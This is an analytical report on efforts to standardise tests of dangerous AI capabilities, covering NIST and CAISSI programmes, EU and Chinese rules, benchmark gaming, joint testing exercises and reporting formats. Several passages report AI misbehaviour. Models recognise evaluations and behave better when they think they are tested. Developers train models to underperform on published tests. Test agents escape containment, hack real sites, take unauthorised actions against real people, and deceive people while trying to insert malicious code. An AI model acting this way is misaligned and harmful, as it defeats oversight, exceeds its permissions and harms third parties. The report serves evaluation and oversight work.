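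NIST is closer to a shared taxonomy in a neighbouring field, attacks on AI systems. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft, open for comment until 18 December, that classifies these attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A taxonomy of dangerous capabilities would need a similar structure, but for harm that people cause with AI systems or that the systems cause themselves. In the draft, "capabilities" refers to what the attacker can do rather than what the AI system can do, so anyone who combines the two vocabularies will have to distinguish the two meanings.

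Formal committees have mostly dealt with AI testing in general. In 2022, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, SC 42, published TS 4213, which covers how to measure how well programs sort items into classes. In 2025 it added TS 42119-2, which explains how to apply the disputed software-testing standard, 29119, to AI systems. Both are Technical Specifications, not full standards.

The European committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, has a closer link to the law. The European Commission asked for standards to support the parts of the EU's AI Act on high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants. A company that follows such a standard can be legally presumed to comply with the matching requirement. But a model's ability to help someone make a weapon falls under a different part of the Act, which covers general-purpose models.

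### Testing by NIST

NIST has started to run common tests of AI models as well as write about them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026 and promised its own data for grading models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary programme with blind test data, open to any model that can connect to NIST's interface and meet the evaluation criteria. The programme will grow in four phases, starting with a limited number of models and tasks. NIST warned against reading too much into early results because the first version has few datasets.

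This is close to the method that worked for fingerprints and faces, but the subjects are different. NIST is starting with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). A good score in genomics would show that a model is useful to biologists. It might also be a reason to test whether the model is dangerous, but it wouldn't show whether it is.

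CAISSI tests models for dangerous capabilities and gets access to them through voluntary agreements. In spring 2026, when it was still called CAISI, the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Executive Gov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Government evaluators may test models before and after public release. By then, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give evaluators a version with weaker safeguards or none.

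Some of this testing can take place in classified settings, with experts from several agencies. The centre has probably learned a lot about which methods work from its forty evaluations, and it drew on this experience for AI 800-2. Outsiders can learn from its advice, but they can't repeat a classified test. The centre is also working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If that succeeds, two institutes might be able to compare results without showing each other their questions.

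### A secret test of hacking ability

In June 2026 President Trump ordered national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that under Executive Order 14409, a model that reaches a classified threshold on this benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks a participating developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

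The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised its voluntary AI safety tests. Officials did not immediately explain what metrics they would use or how they would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). They also did not disclose when the tests would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

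The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

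There are good reasons to keep the questions secret, since developers could train on them and a foreign government could use them to improve its own hacking tools. But these reasons don't apply to everything else. NIST kept its fingerprints and photographs from developers for decades while publishing its methods, definitions and results. The government could likewise publish what kinds of attack it tests, how many attempts a model gets and how it counts a success. Currently, nobody outside the government can check which models fall under "covered frontier model", so other countries can't adopt the category.

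The Federation of American Scientists objects mainly that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that research centres under contract to the Defense Department assess the evaluation standards, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Such centres could catch technical errors, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. They would help foreign institutes less, because those institutes would still have to take the results on trust.

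Tests of hacking ability can cause damage. Shortly before the August announcement, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company. In October, NIST and the government's cybersecurity agency, with help from the NSA, issued ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. ISSSource's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) notes that the practices apply to both training and evaluation, especially of unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. A shared test method would need similar rules, much as a laboratory protocol for viruses includes rules on containment.

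The companies' own safety pact of September 2026 adds little on method, since TechSpot reported that signatories can apparently choose their own evaluators.

### Rules with legal force in Europe and China

The EU has the strongest law on these tests, the AI Act. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* explains that since August 2025 the Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the systemic risks their models may pose. The Act treats a model as advanced enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, unless the provider can show otherwise. The amount of computation is easy to define but is only a rough measure of danger. The Act as adopted allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

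*Overview of the Code of Practice*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the code's chapter on safety and security, which is for developers of models with systemic risk. The code lists four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the AI system. Of all the efforts here, this is the closest to an official list of dangerous capabilities, though its categories are very broad.

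NAAIMES notes that the code also requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A hacking test lacks internal validity if the model found the answers in a leftover file. It lacks external validity if the model can break into the test network but not into real ones. It is not reproducible if a second team with the same set-up gets a different result.

These conditions concern the quality of a test, and each developer can choose its own test to meet them. One company might measure biological risk with multiple-choice questions and another with a laboratory trial, and each could argue that it complies. Signing the code is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign has to satisfy the law in another way. Under the Act, developers can rely on the code until there is a European standard for these duties, which is not yet finished.

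China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has been more willing to set numbers. In a technical document of February 2024, it told companies that offer generative AI to the public to keep at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. Companies use these assessments when they register their services with the authorities.

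The Chinese rules are therefore closer to a complete procedure than the European ones, but they measure a different quantity. The 31 risks in the 2024 document mainly concern forbidden political content, discrimination, and violations of commercial and personal rights. The test measures what a service will say with its safeguards on, not what the model could help someone do. Companies also write their own test questions, so a company with an easy question bank will pass more easily.

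The main efforts compare as follows:

| Effort | What it covers | Openness | Who has to follow it | Biology, chemistry, cyber or autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI 800-2 | automated benchmarks | public draft, comments not published | nobody | a general method |
| NIST's SP 2400-801 | uplift | public draft | nobody | none named in the title |
| International Network's guidance | running existing automated tests | public | nobody | a general method, without agent tasks |
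| NIST's TEVV zero draft and AI 200-2 | planning an organisation's own tests | public outline and draft | nobody | a general method |
| SC 42's specifications | testing AI systems in general | published specifications | nobody, unless a law or contract cites them | a general method |
| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | performance on blind data | public programme, secret test data | those who choose to enter | genomics, but as a science |
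| CAISSI's agreements | models before and after release | partly classified | companies that sign | biology, chemistry and cyber |
| White House tests | hacking ability | classified | companies that choose to take part | cyber |
| EU law and code of practice | evaluation of systemic risks | public rules | providers of the most advanced models, though the code is optional | all four, with autonomy under loss of control |
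| Chinese standard | answers from public AI services | public rules | in practice, companies that register a service | mainly forbidden content |

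## What makes agreement on these tests fail

If one of these efforts produced a test that every government accepted, developers would want a good result on it whether or not their models had become safer. European carmakers were in that position for about two decades.

### Cars designed for the test

Until 2017, European regulators used the New European Driving Cycle to measure a new car's fuel use and emissions. A driver in a laboratory ran the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes. Every car followed the same pattern, so buyers could compare the results, but carmakers also knew the pattern in advance. The pattern was gentle, with one stretch that allowed 26 seconds to get from standstill to 50 kilometres an hour. Manufacturers could also legally exploit tolerances in the rules, for example by starting the test with a fully charged battery.

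Researchers at the International Council on Clean Transportation compared the official figures with the fuel that drivers really used. New cars emitted about 9 percent more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 42 percent more in 2015. Over the same years, the average official figure for new cars in the EU fell from roughly 170 grams per kilometre to 120. The corresponding figures for the road are

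2001: 170 × 1.09 ≈ 185

2015: 120 × 1.42 ≈ 170

An official improvement of 29 percent was therefore only about 8 percent on the road.

Most of that gap was legal, but Volkswagen broke the law. Its engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* recounts. On the road, some of its diesels emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as American rules allowed. The US Environmental Protection Agency exposed the cheating in 2015, after researchers drove the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

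The EU began to phase in a longer and faster laboratory test in 2017, together with a road test for nitrogen oxides and particles. Varying traffic and weather make a road test harder to design cars for, but they also make its results less repeatable. Regulators at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. New cars now also record their own fuel use, so regulators can measure the gap between official and actual emissions. When the European Commission first analysed these records in 2024, petrol and diesel cars were emitting about a fifth more carbon dioxide than their official figures, a smaller gap than under the old test.

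### From a score to the next model

A carmaker's engineers need years to study a test and design an engine for it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that AI developers can skip most of this work, because they can use a benchmark score directly as the reward in training, without anyone having to understand the test or think of a way around it. The essay also gives examples of accidental adaptation. OpenAI disclosed that it had inadvertently mixed several standard benchmarks into GPT-4's training data, and the report on Meta's Llama 2 identified similar contamination.

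The argument is too strong for a secret test, since a developer can't train a model on questions it doesn't have. NIST kept its fingerprints from developers for this reason, and the AI evaluation platform that Kelley described also relies on data that developers have not seen. Secrecy prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar questions they write themselves, or submit several versions and keep the one that scores best. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can also record every question an evaluator sends, unless a contract or technical safeguard prevents it.

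A developer may want its model to score low on a test of dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model correctly answers 60 percent of a set of published virology questions, and the developer then trains it to fail them, lowering its score to 20 percent. If the model still correctly answers 55 percent of equally hard secret questions, the training has hidden its knowledge on the published test but removed little of it. Secret questions can reveal this, but they can't show whether either set tests much of what making a weapon requires.

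An essay in Issues in Science and Technology calls secret and frequently changed questions necessary but only a "first-order solution". It recommends that oversight bodies regularly check whether scores still track what they should, and that they use several evaluators with different incentives. Warning signs include abrupt saturation, when models suddenly reach the top of the scale, and benchmark gains that don't show up in practice. The essay also proposes that every major evaluation framework expire unless someone revalidates it. ISO's rule is milder, since a committee must review a standard but may simply confirm it.

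Expiry dates for tests seem sensible, though each replacement breaks the series of results. Testers can limit this problem by running the old and new tests side by side for a while. Checking scores against real outcomes is harder. Regulators could compare emissions tests with millions of fuel records, but there is no such record of people making biological weapons with AI. According to the essay, a NIST report from March 2026 found that methods and even common terms for monitoring AI systems after release are still at an early stage.

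### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers designed its software to recognise a test. There is now direct evidence that leading AI models can also recognise an evaluation, and sometimes its purpose, without anyone having intended this.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the effect on its measured rate of bad behaviour can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction m of ordinary cases, recognises a fraction r of the test cases, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The test then gives

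measured rate = (1 − r) × m

Two models might each behave badly in 5 percent of cases in use, but never in cases they recognise as tests. If the earlier model recognises 40 percent of the test cases, its measured rate of bad behaviour is 3 percent. If the later model recognises 90 percent, its measured rate is 0.5 percent. The later model would look six times as safe, although both behave equally badly in use.

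Capability tests are less vulnerable to a model recognising that it is being tested, at least when the model succeeds. A model that breaks into a well-designed test network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested. If it fails, it may have lacked the ability or may not have tried. Recognition therefore weakens a claim that a model is safe much more than a claim that it is dangerous. Two institutes can still disagree about a model's abilities if the model recognises only one of their tests.

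Models also mistake real situations for tests. OpenAI describes a hacking exercise in which the testing company Irregular gave the fictional target a name that happened to match a real website. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the model attacked the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. More realistic tests make models less likely to recognize that they are being tested, but may also make it harder for them to detect when their actions have real victims.

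### What testers can publish

If testers publish a good question about making a pathogen, it may teach an attacker something and can end up in the next model's training data. But if they keep it secret, other laboratories can't repeat the test or find its mistakes.

The US centre for AI testing keeps its questions secret. In June 2026, administration officials also told it to pause public reports on the models it had reviewed, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was to last while the government implemented a new executive order. It came amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

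The reports drew questions from both parties in Congress. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about them in June. Khanna (2026), a Democratic representative, asked the Commerce Department in August why the centre had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The finding that a chatbot repeats propaganda can't be used to build a weapon, so the danger of misuse doesn't justify withholding it. That danger is a better reason to withhold a detailed account of how a model broke into a network.

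Institutes can compare some results without exchanging questions if both also test the same older model. Here are invented scores on two secret tests:

| | Institute A's test | Institute B's test |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, tested by both | 40% | 25% |
| New model | 60% | 45% |
| Difference | 20 points | 20 points |

B's questions are harder, but both institutes find the same improvement. If B had found an improvement of only 5 points, the institutes would know their tests probably measured different things and could look for the cause. The older model serves the same purpose as the reference insulin that laboratories inject alongside a new batch. Outsiders would still have to trust both institutes, and two institutes that overlooked the same problem could agree and be wrong.

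### Tests that expire before the standard

In July 2025, Epoch AI added the most difficult tier to FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model at the time solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, 14 months after adding it. An ISO committee may take 36 months just to reach its final vote on a standard.

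Tests of hacking ability have stayed useful for even less time. In April 2026, a model became the first to complete a simulated attack, built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built a series of harder simulations. The hardest had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models in the title had solved this hardest simulation in every completed run, with their safeguards disabled. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The simulation clearly separates GPT-5.6 Sol from its two successors, but it can't show which successor is the better hacker or how much harder a network either could defeat.

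Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to be challenging for years are "saturated in months". In response, Irregular released a new hacking benchmark in June, and several other companies have been developing their own. A standards committee therefore has to choose among more tests in less time.

The pace of change is itself uncertain. AISI measures hacking ability by the length of task a model can complete, as METR does for software. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows over t months by a factor of

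2^(t/d)

The table applies this to the 38 weeks that ISO's voting and comment periods take at their default lengths, and to the full 36 months:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 38 weeks | Growth in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 8 months | 2 times | 23 times |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 4 times | 200 times |
| METR, mostly software, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 5 times | 1,000 times |

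The last column shows why a committee would be unwise to write particular questions into a standard. It is not a forecast, because nobody knows whether these trends will last three years.

A committee can instead standardise the method and let testers replace the questions. For example, the definition of a false match rate has stayed the same since 2002, while face recognition software has improved greatly. This approach is the best answer to the problem of speed, but it works only while the type of test stays the same. The International Network's first guidance leaves agents for later, although developers already release many models as agents.

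### When the test does the damage

AISI had to stop some of its testing in the summer of 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. The institute gave the agents access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

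In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people in the attempt. A human volunteer rejected the code. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Its investigation has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise.

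Faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to think no permitted solution existed. They only partly explain why it broke the limits, because it also did so in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

The incident also affected the exercise as a measurement, because testers usually treat repeated runs as independent, but some agents found and used accounts and material that earlier agents had left on the internet. Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 percent, but that figure is a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one connected series, and a different mix of models would have changed the share.

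AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed the design of its tests, and was able to resume most evaluation activity, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The changes were clearly necessary, but they also alter what the tests measure. An agent with restricted internet access has fewer tools than a real attacker, so a lower score after October might be due to the new restrictions rather than a weaker model. Institutes that want comparable results will have to agree on containment as well as tasks and scoring.

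Irregular also paused its evaluations after its model reached the real website. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports security expert Bruce Schneier's praise for AISI's work and his argument that giving up such tests would be worse, because attackers will use the models anyway and defenders need to know what the models can do. Schneier is right that defenders need this knowledge, but a shared standard would encourage more laboratories to run these tests, and many of them would have fewer security staff than AISI. Strict containment rules would keep the weakest laboratories out, leaving fewer independent groups to check each other's results.

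### Who controls the testers

NIST's AI centre, CAISSI, is in a weaker position than the team that ranks face recognition software. An Associated Press investigation from 8 November 2026, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), found that the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent leader, so the head of NIST was filling in. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed.

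Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the government had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had already invited both to help manage the centre.

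Others think closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It could use both, since a centre that can't afford enough specialists and has to rely on developers' own tests isn't independent in any useful sense. But Congress could provide money without this arrangement. A draft bill would authorise $100 million for the centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but its sponsors had not introduced it by the summer. An attempt to add more funding to another bill failed on a procedural rule. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That may be good policy, but it is a little awkward for the centre that a company it tests is lobbying for its budget.

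On 24 November, 16 days after the Associated Press story, NIST published its draft on evaluating uplift, so the White House connection has not stopped the centre from issuing technical guidance. This is limited evidence of independence, because guidance on method doesn't embarrass any company. A critical report on a leading American model would be stronger evidence.

Testers also depend on AI developers, who can often withhold access to a new model. Carmakers can't keep a new car from the laboratory, because they need official approval to sell it in Europe or America. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that neither company would let AISI test its new models, and noted that Anthropic had already declined once that month. AISI published results on two GPT-6 models in December, so it had not permanently lost access to OpenAI's models. But an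 institute that relies on goodwill has to consider whether a harsh report will lose it access to the next model, even if nobody makes a threat.

### Borrowed authority

Companies also run and publish their own evaluations, which Abdu and Jacobs criticise for relying on the authority of standards. In other industries, an evaluation checks whether a product meets a standard people have already agreed on, but in AI the evaluation comes first and is used in place of a standard. People expect standards to be neutral and expert, so they tend to see the evaluation that way too, although nobody has had to consult the affected groups or answer their objections.

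A company that writes a safety test can present itself as an authority on the test's subject. Abdu and Jacobs cite OpenAI's claim to be leading the way in safety, which it supports with its work on child protection, bias and elections. These subjects have their own specialists, who may disagree with AI engineers about what counts as harm. New benchmarks also appear constantly, with little agreement on which one suits which purpose, so a company can choose the ones its product scores well on.

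Much of this applies to tests of dangerous capabilities. The European code lets each company choose its own tests. Scale AI's partnership with CAISSI gives a company's benchmark, DualChem, some of the government's prestige, although no standards committee debated how its score should be interpreted.

The argument is weaker on how much the comparison with standards matters. Abdu and Jacobs document how companies and officials talk, but they don't show that officials trust a test more because it resembles a standard. A politician might rely on company tests only because there are no others.

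Abdu and Jacobs also want meaningful standards to come before evaluations. In biometrics, common tests came first and an international standard followed years later. A committee that had to define biological uplift before anyone ran a trial would probably have guessed wrong about what novices find difficult.

They don't believe that making evaluations more like standards would solve the problem, because appearing more neutral could make the political choices even harder to see. The dispute over the software-testing standard 29119 supports their view. The standard went through the full procedure, and its critics still had good reason to ask for evidence that it worked. Official approval of a company's benchmark wouldn't show that the benchmark works either, and a company that runs the test itself could still decide not to publish a bad result.

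## The order in which a shared taxonomy could be built

In biometrics, engineers ran common tests and argued over terms for more than a decade before ISO and IEC published a standard, and buyers still set the limits. Tests of dangerous AI capabilities could develop in a similar order, though the steps would overlap because people who compare results soon find problems with their terms.

| Step | What people must agree on | Possible host | What exists | Sign that it worked |
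|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Names | which capabilities to test, and what to call each kind of test | an industry forum for drafts, a formal committee later | separate lists from companies and governments | different people sort the same tests the same way |
| 2. Report format | which details every report gives | a network of government institutes | a checklist for chemical and biological tests | readers can tell why two scores differ |
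| 3. Reference tasks | who keeps the tasks, who may use them and when to replace them | a body with no stake in the scores | public benchmarks, and secret ones in separate hands | several evaluators use the same tasks, and faults get corrected |
| 4. Comparisons | one protocol, one model version, and when to reveal results | a network of government institutes | three joint exercises | gaps between evaluators shrink from round to round |
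| 5. Uncertainties | which sources of error to count | a measurement institute such as NIST | methods for a single evaluator's results | results differ about as much as the stated uncertainties imply |
| 6. Thresholds | how much risk is acceptable | legislatures and regulators | companies' own thresholds | two evaluators reach the same verdict on a model |

Naming is the easiest step to check. Several people can independently sort the same tests into the proposed categories, as six raters once did with software defects. If they often disagree, the categories need revising.

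### A common report format

The most detailed proposal for a report format is STREAM, short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks and has 28 criteria:

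| Category | Criteria | What the report should give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | the capability and threat in question; the results that would confirm or rule out concern; an example question and answer |
| Construction and marking | 9 | the number and type of questions; the source of the marking rules and checks on them; who or what marked the answers, how, and how well markers agreed |
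| Elicitation | 3 | the exact model version; the safeguards in place; the prompting and tools |
| Performance | 3 | average or best scores; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | who the human participants were, how they worked and how they scored; or the reason for having none, and another comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | the overall conclusion; what would prove it wrong; a forecast for the near future; the time allowed for interpretation before release; notable disagreements |

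No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only to human markers and others only to AI markers. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement. STREAM covers only the reporting, so a thorough report on a bad test would still score well.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the criteria. All three reports predate STREAM, so the study is a baseline for later comparisons and doesn't measure compliance.

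Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were met in full. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the conditions under which its conclusion would be wrong. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-documented test in OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 in Anthropic's and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's. Reed and colleagues all helped to write STREAM, but two of them rated most tests separately, and the companies could object to the ratings.

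The study also shows that reported scores can hide a difference between two models. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 percent on a virology test, which suggests no progress, but it had used a version in which the model picks one answer. When SecureBio, which wrote the test, later asked both models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had said which version it used, but few readers could have known that the easier version might no longer separate the two models.

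*Evaluation Cards* (2026) has since proposed a looser format that links each report to data from the test runs and to information about the benchmark. Rival formats will do little harm if they all require the same core details, but software engineers ended up with five standards for functional size.

### Reference tasks and their custodian

Evaluators would use reference tasks to check their measurements against a shared standard, as certified steel blocks are used to check hardness testers. The tasks' custodian would have to keep them secret, correct faults, offer them to all evaluators on the same terms, and replace them when models can reliably solve them.

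The custodian also needs to be independent. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, sets conditions for outside evaluators who work within AI companies. Leading AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make their payment depend on the findings. The same conditions would suit a custodian. Some evaluators already follow similar rules. SecureBio follows a standard from the same forum and has published findings separately from the developers whose models it assessed.

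### Three joint exercises

The International Network has come closest to an interlaboratory comparison. In its first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B. They used school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and a reading test that includes unanswerable questions (SQuAD2.0). The American team also ran a test in fourteen languages. International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) gives the scores:

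| Institute | Mathematics | Reading | Prompts for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before debugging) | 77.5 | four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | no examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | no examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

All three teams prompted the model in nearly the same way on the mathematics problems, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same worked examples. The three teams' first results still differed by up to 6.5 points. When the teams compared code and transcripts, they found differences in how they had extracted the answers and how long they had let the model reason. On the reading test, they deliberately varied the prompts, and the scores differed by up to 9.4 points.

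This was a good way to find the causes, but it doesn't show how much institutes' results would differ if they worked alone. Unlike a laboratory in a kilogram comparison, Singapore's team corrected its result after seeing the others' work. The Network suggested that institutes register their methods in advance.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

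The same nine members ran the third exercise, which tested agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. In one part, led by Singapore, two unnamed models worked on 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in each of nine languages. People and two other AI models then judged whether the agents had behaved safely. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that the AI judges disagreed with the people on about 23 and 28 percent of tasks. If an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it, but some AI judges passed it.

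In the other part, led by the UK, institutes tested two open models on hacking puzzles from two public benchmarks, Intercode (79 tasks) and the harder Cybench (40 tasks). The American centre did not take part, but the institutes used its published version of Cybench. They changed one setting at a time:

| Change | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts, or one tool fewer | no significant effect | no significant effect |
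| Twice the limit on tokens | almost no extra successes | almost no extra successes |
| More random output (temperature from 0.55 to 1.15) | Intercode score fell by 39 percent | little effect |
| Cybench instead of Intercode | 10.5 percent instead of 67.5 | 8.2 percent instead of 56.5 |

The findings on temperature also show why reports need checking. The analysis attributes the decline to Model E in several places, but the conclusions attribute it to Model F, and UK AISI's summary repeats that attribution.

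The rule for counting successes could matter more than any of the settings. Each model tried every task ten times. Model F solved 45 of Intercode's 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, so its score would be 57 percentage points higher if one success per task were enough than if all ten attempts had to succeed. For Model E the difference would be 49 points.

Some tasks were faulty. In one, the instructions referred to a file as encrypt.txt when its name was encrypt.py, and four of ten attempts failed as a result. Seah and colleagues found signs of faults in the test environment in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13 percent of Model E's. A custodian could correct such faults once for everybody.

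Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) have since jointly evaluated how agents handle sensitive data in ordinary use, following up a question from this exercise. In a full comparison, every institute would run the same tasks on the same model without seeing the others' results. The Network could then publish degrees of equivalence, as the kilogram laboratories do.

### Uncertainties that include the method

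In the first exercise, the British and American teams stated uncertainties of 0.4 and 0.3 points for reading scores that were 9.4 points apart. Those figures could not have covered the choice of prompt. A fuller statement would add a term for the method:

u² = u(runs)² + u(method)²

The three reading scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, which gives a rough value for u(method) when evaluators choose their own prompts. For the mathematics problems, the standard deviation fell from 3.4 points to 0.9 after debugging. Three institutes are too few for a precise estimate, but the improvement is large. Evaluators can estimate u(method) only by comparing their results, so full statements of uncertainty have to come after the joint exercises.

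### Why thresholds come last in a standards body

If the reading test had measured dangerous knowledge and governments had set a limit of 80, the same model would have been over the limit in the United States and under it in Britain and Singapore. Its developer would have had good reason to dispute the verdict.

As with drink-driving, measurement experts should not set the limit alone. Once a score can block a release, every company has a reason to fight for the prompts, tools and counting rules that suit it, so it is easier to settle the method before anyone knows which side of the limit their product will be on.

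The opposing view is that nobody can know what to measure until someone decides what would be unacceptable. In the *Singapore Consensus*, one purpose of assessing risk is to find out whether it crosses a threshold that requires action. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) builds its tests of uplift around thresholds, with standard descriptions of the attackers and their resources. The threshold also determines how precise a test needs to be. If a model scores 10 percent and the threshold is 50 percent, a crude test is enough. Without a threshold, institutes could spend years perfecting measurements that affect no decision.

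This is a strong argument for deciding early which harm matters, who might cause it and what decision depends on the test. These choices belong in the first step, along with the names, but that step doesn't require a numerical limit. The companies' own thresholds mostly describe outcomes in words, and testers have been able to design tests from them. The exact limit can wait until evaluators know how far their results differ.

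Regulators can't wait that long, since models may improve greatly while a committee works. They can set provisional limits that trigger further checks and allow for uncertainty. If errors follow a normal distribution and a regulator wants at most a 5 percent chance of missing a model that is really at the limit, it should act at

trigger = limit − 1.64u

With a limit of 50, the checks would start at about 42 if the uncertainty were 4.7 points and at 48.5 if it were 0.9. Developers would gain from agreeing on methods, because fewer of their models would face extra checks.

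Regulators can also require full reports now. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* offers one format for risk reports that three sets of rules, including the EU's code of practice, already require. For high-stakes decisions, regulators could ask for two independent evaluations and have the evaluators explain any disagreement. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to allow and encourage this.

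### Help with cyberattacks, from names to thresholds

Hacking is probably the easiest category to start with, because a program can often check whether an attack worked. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) draws on discussions among the Forum's member companies and supplies much of the material for this category.

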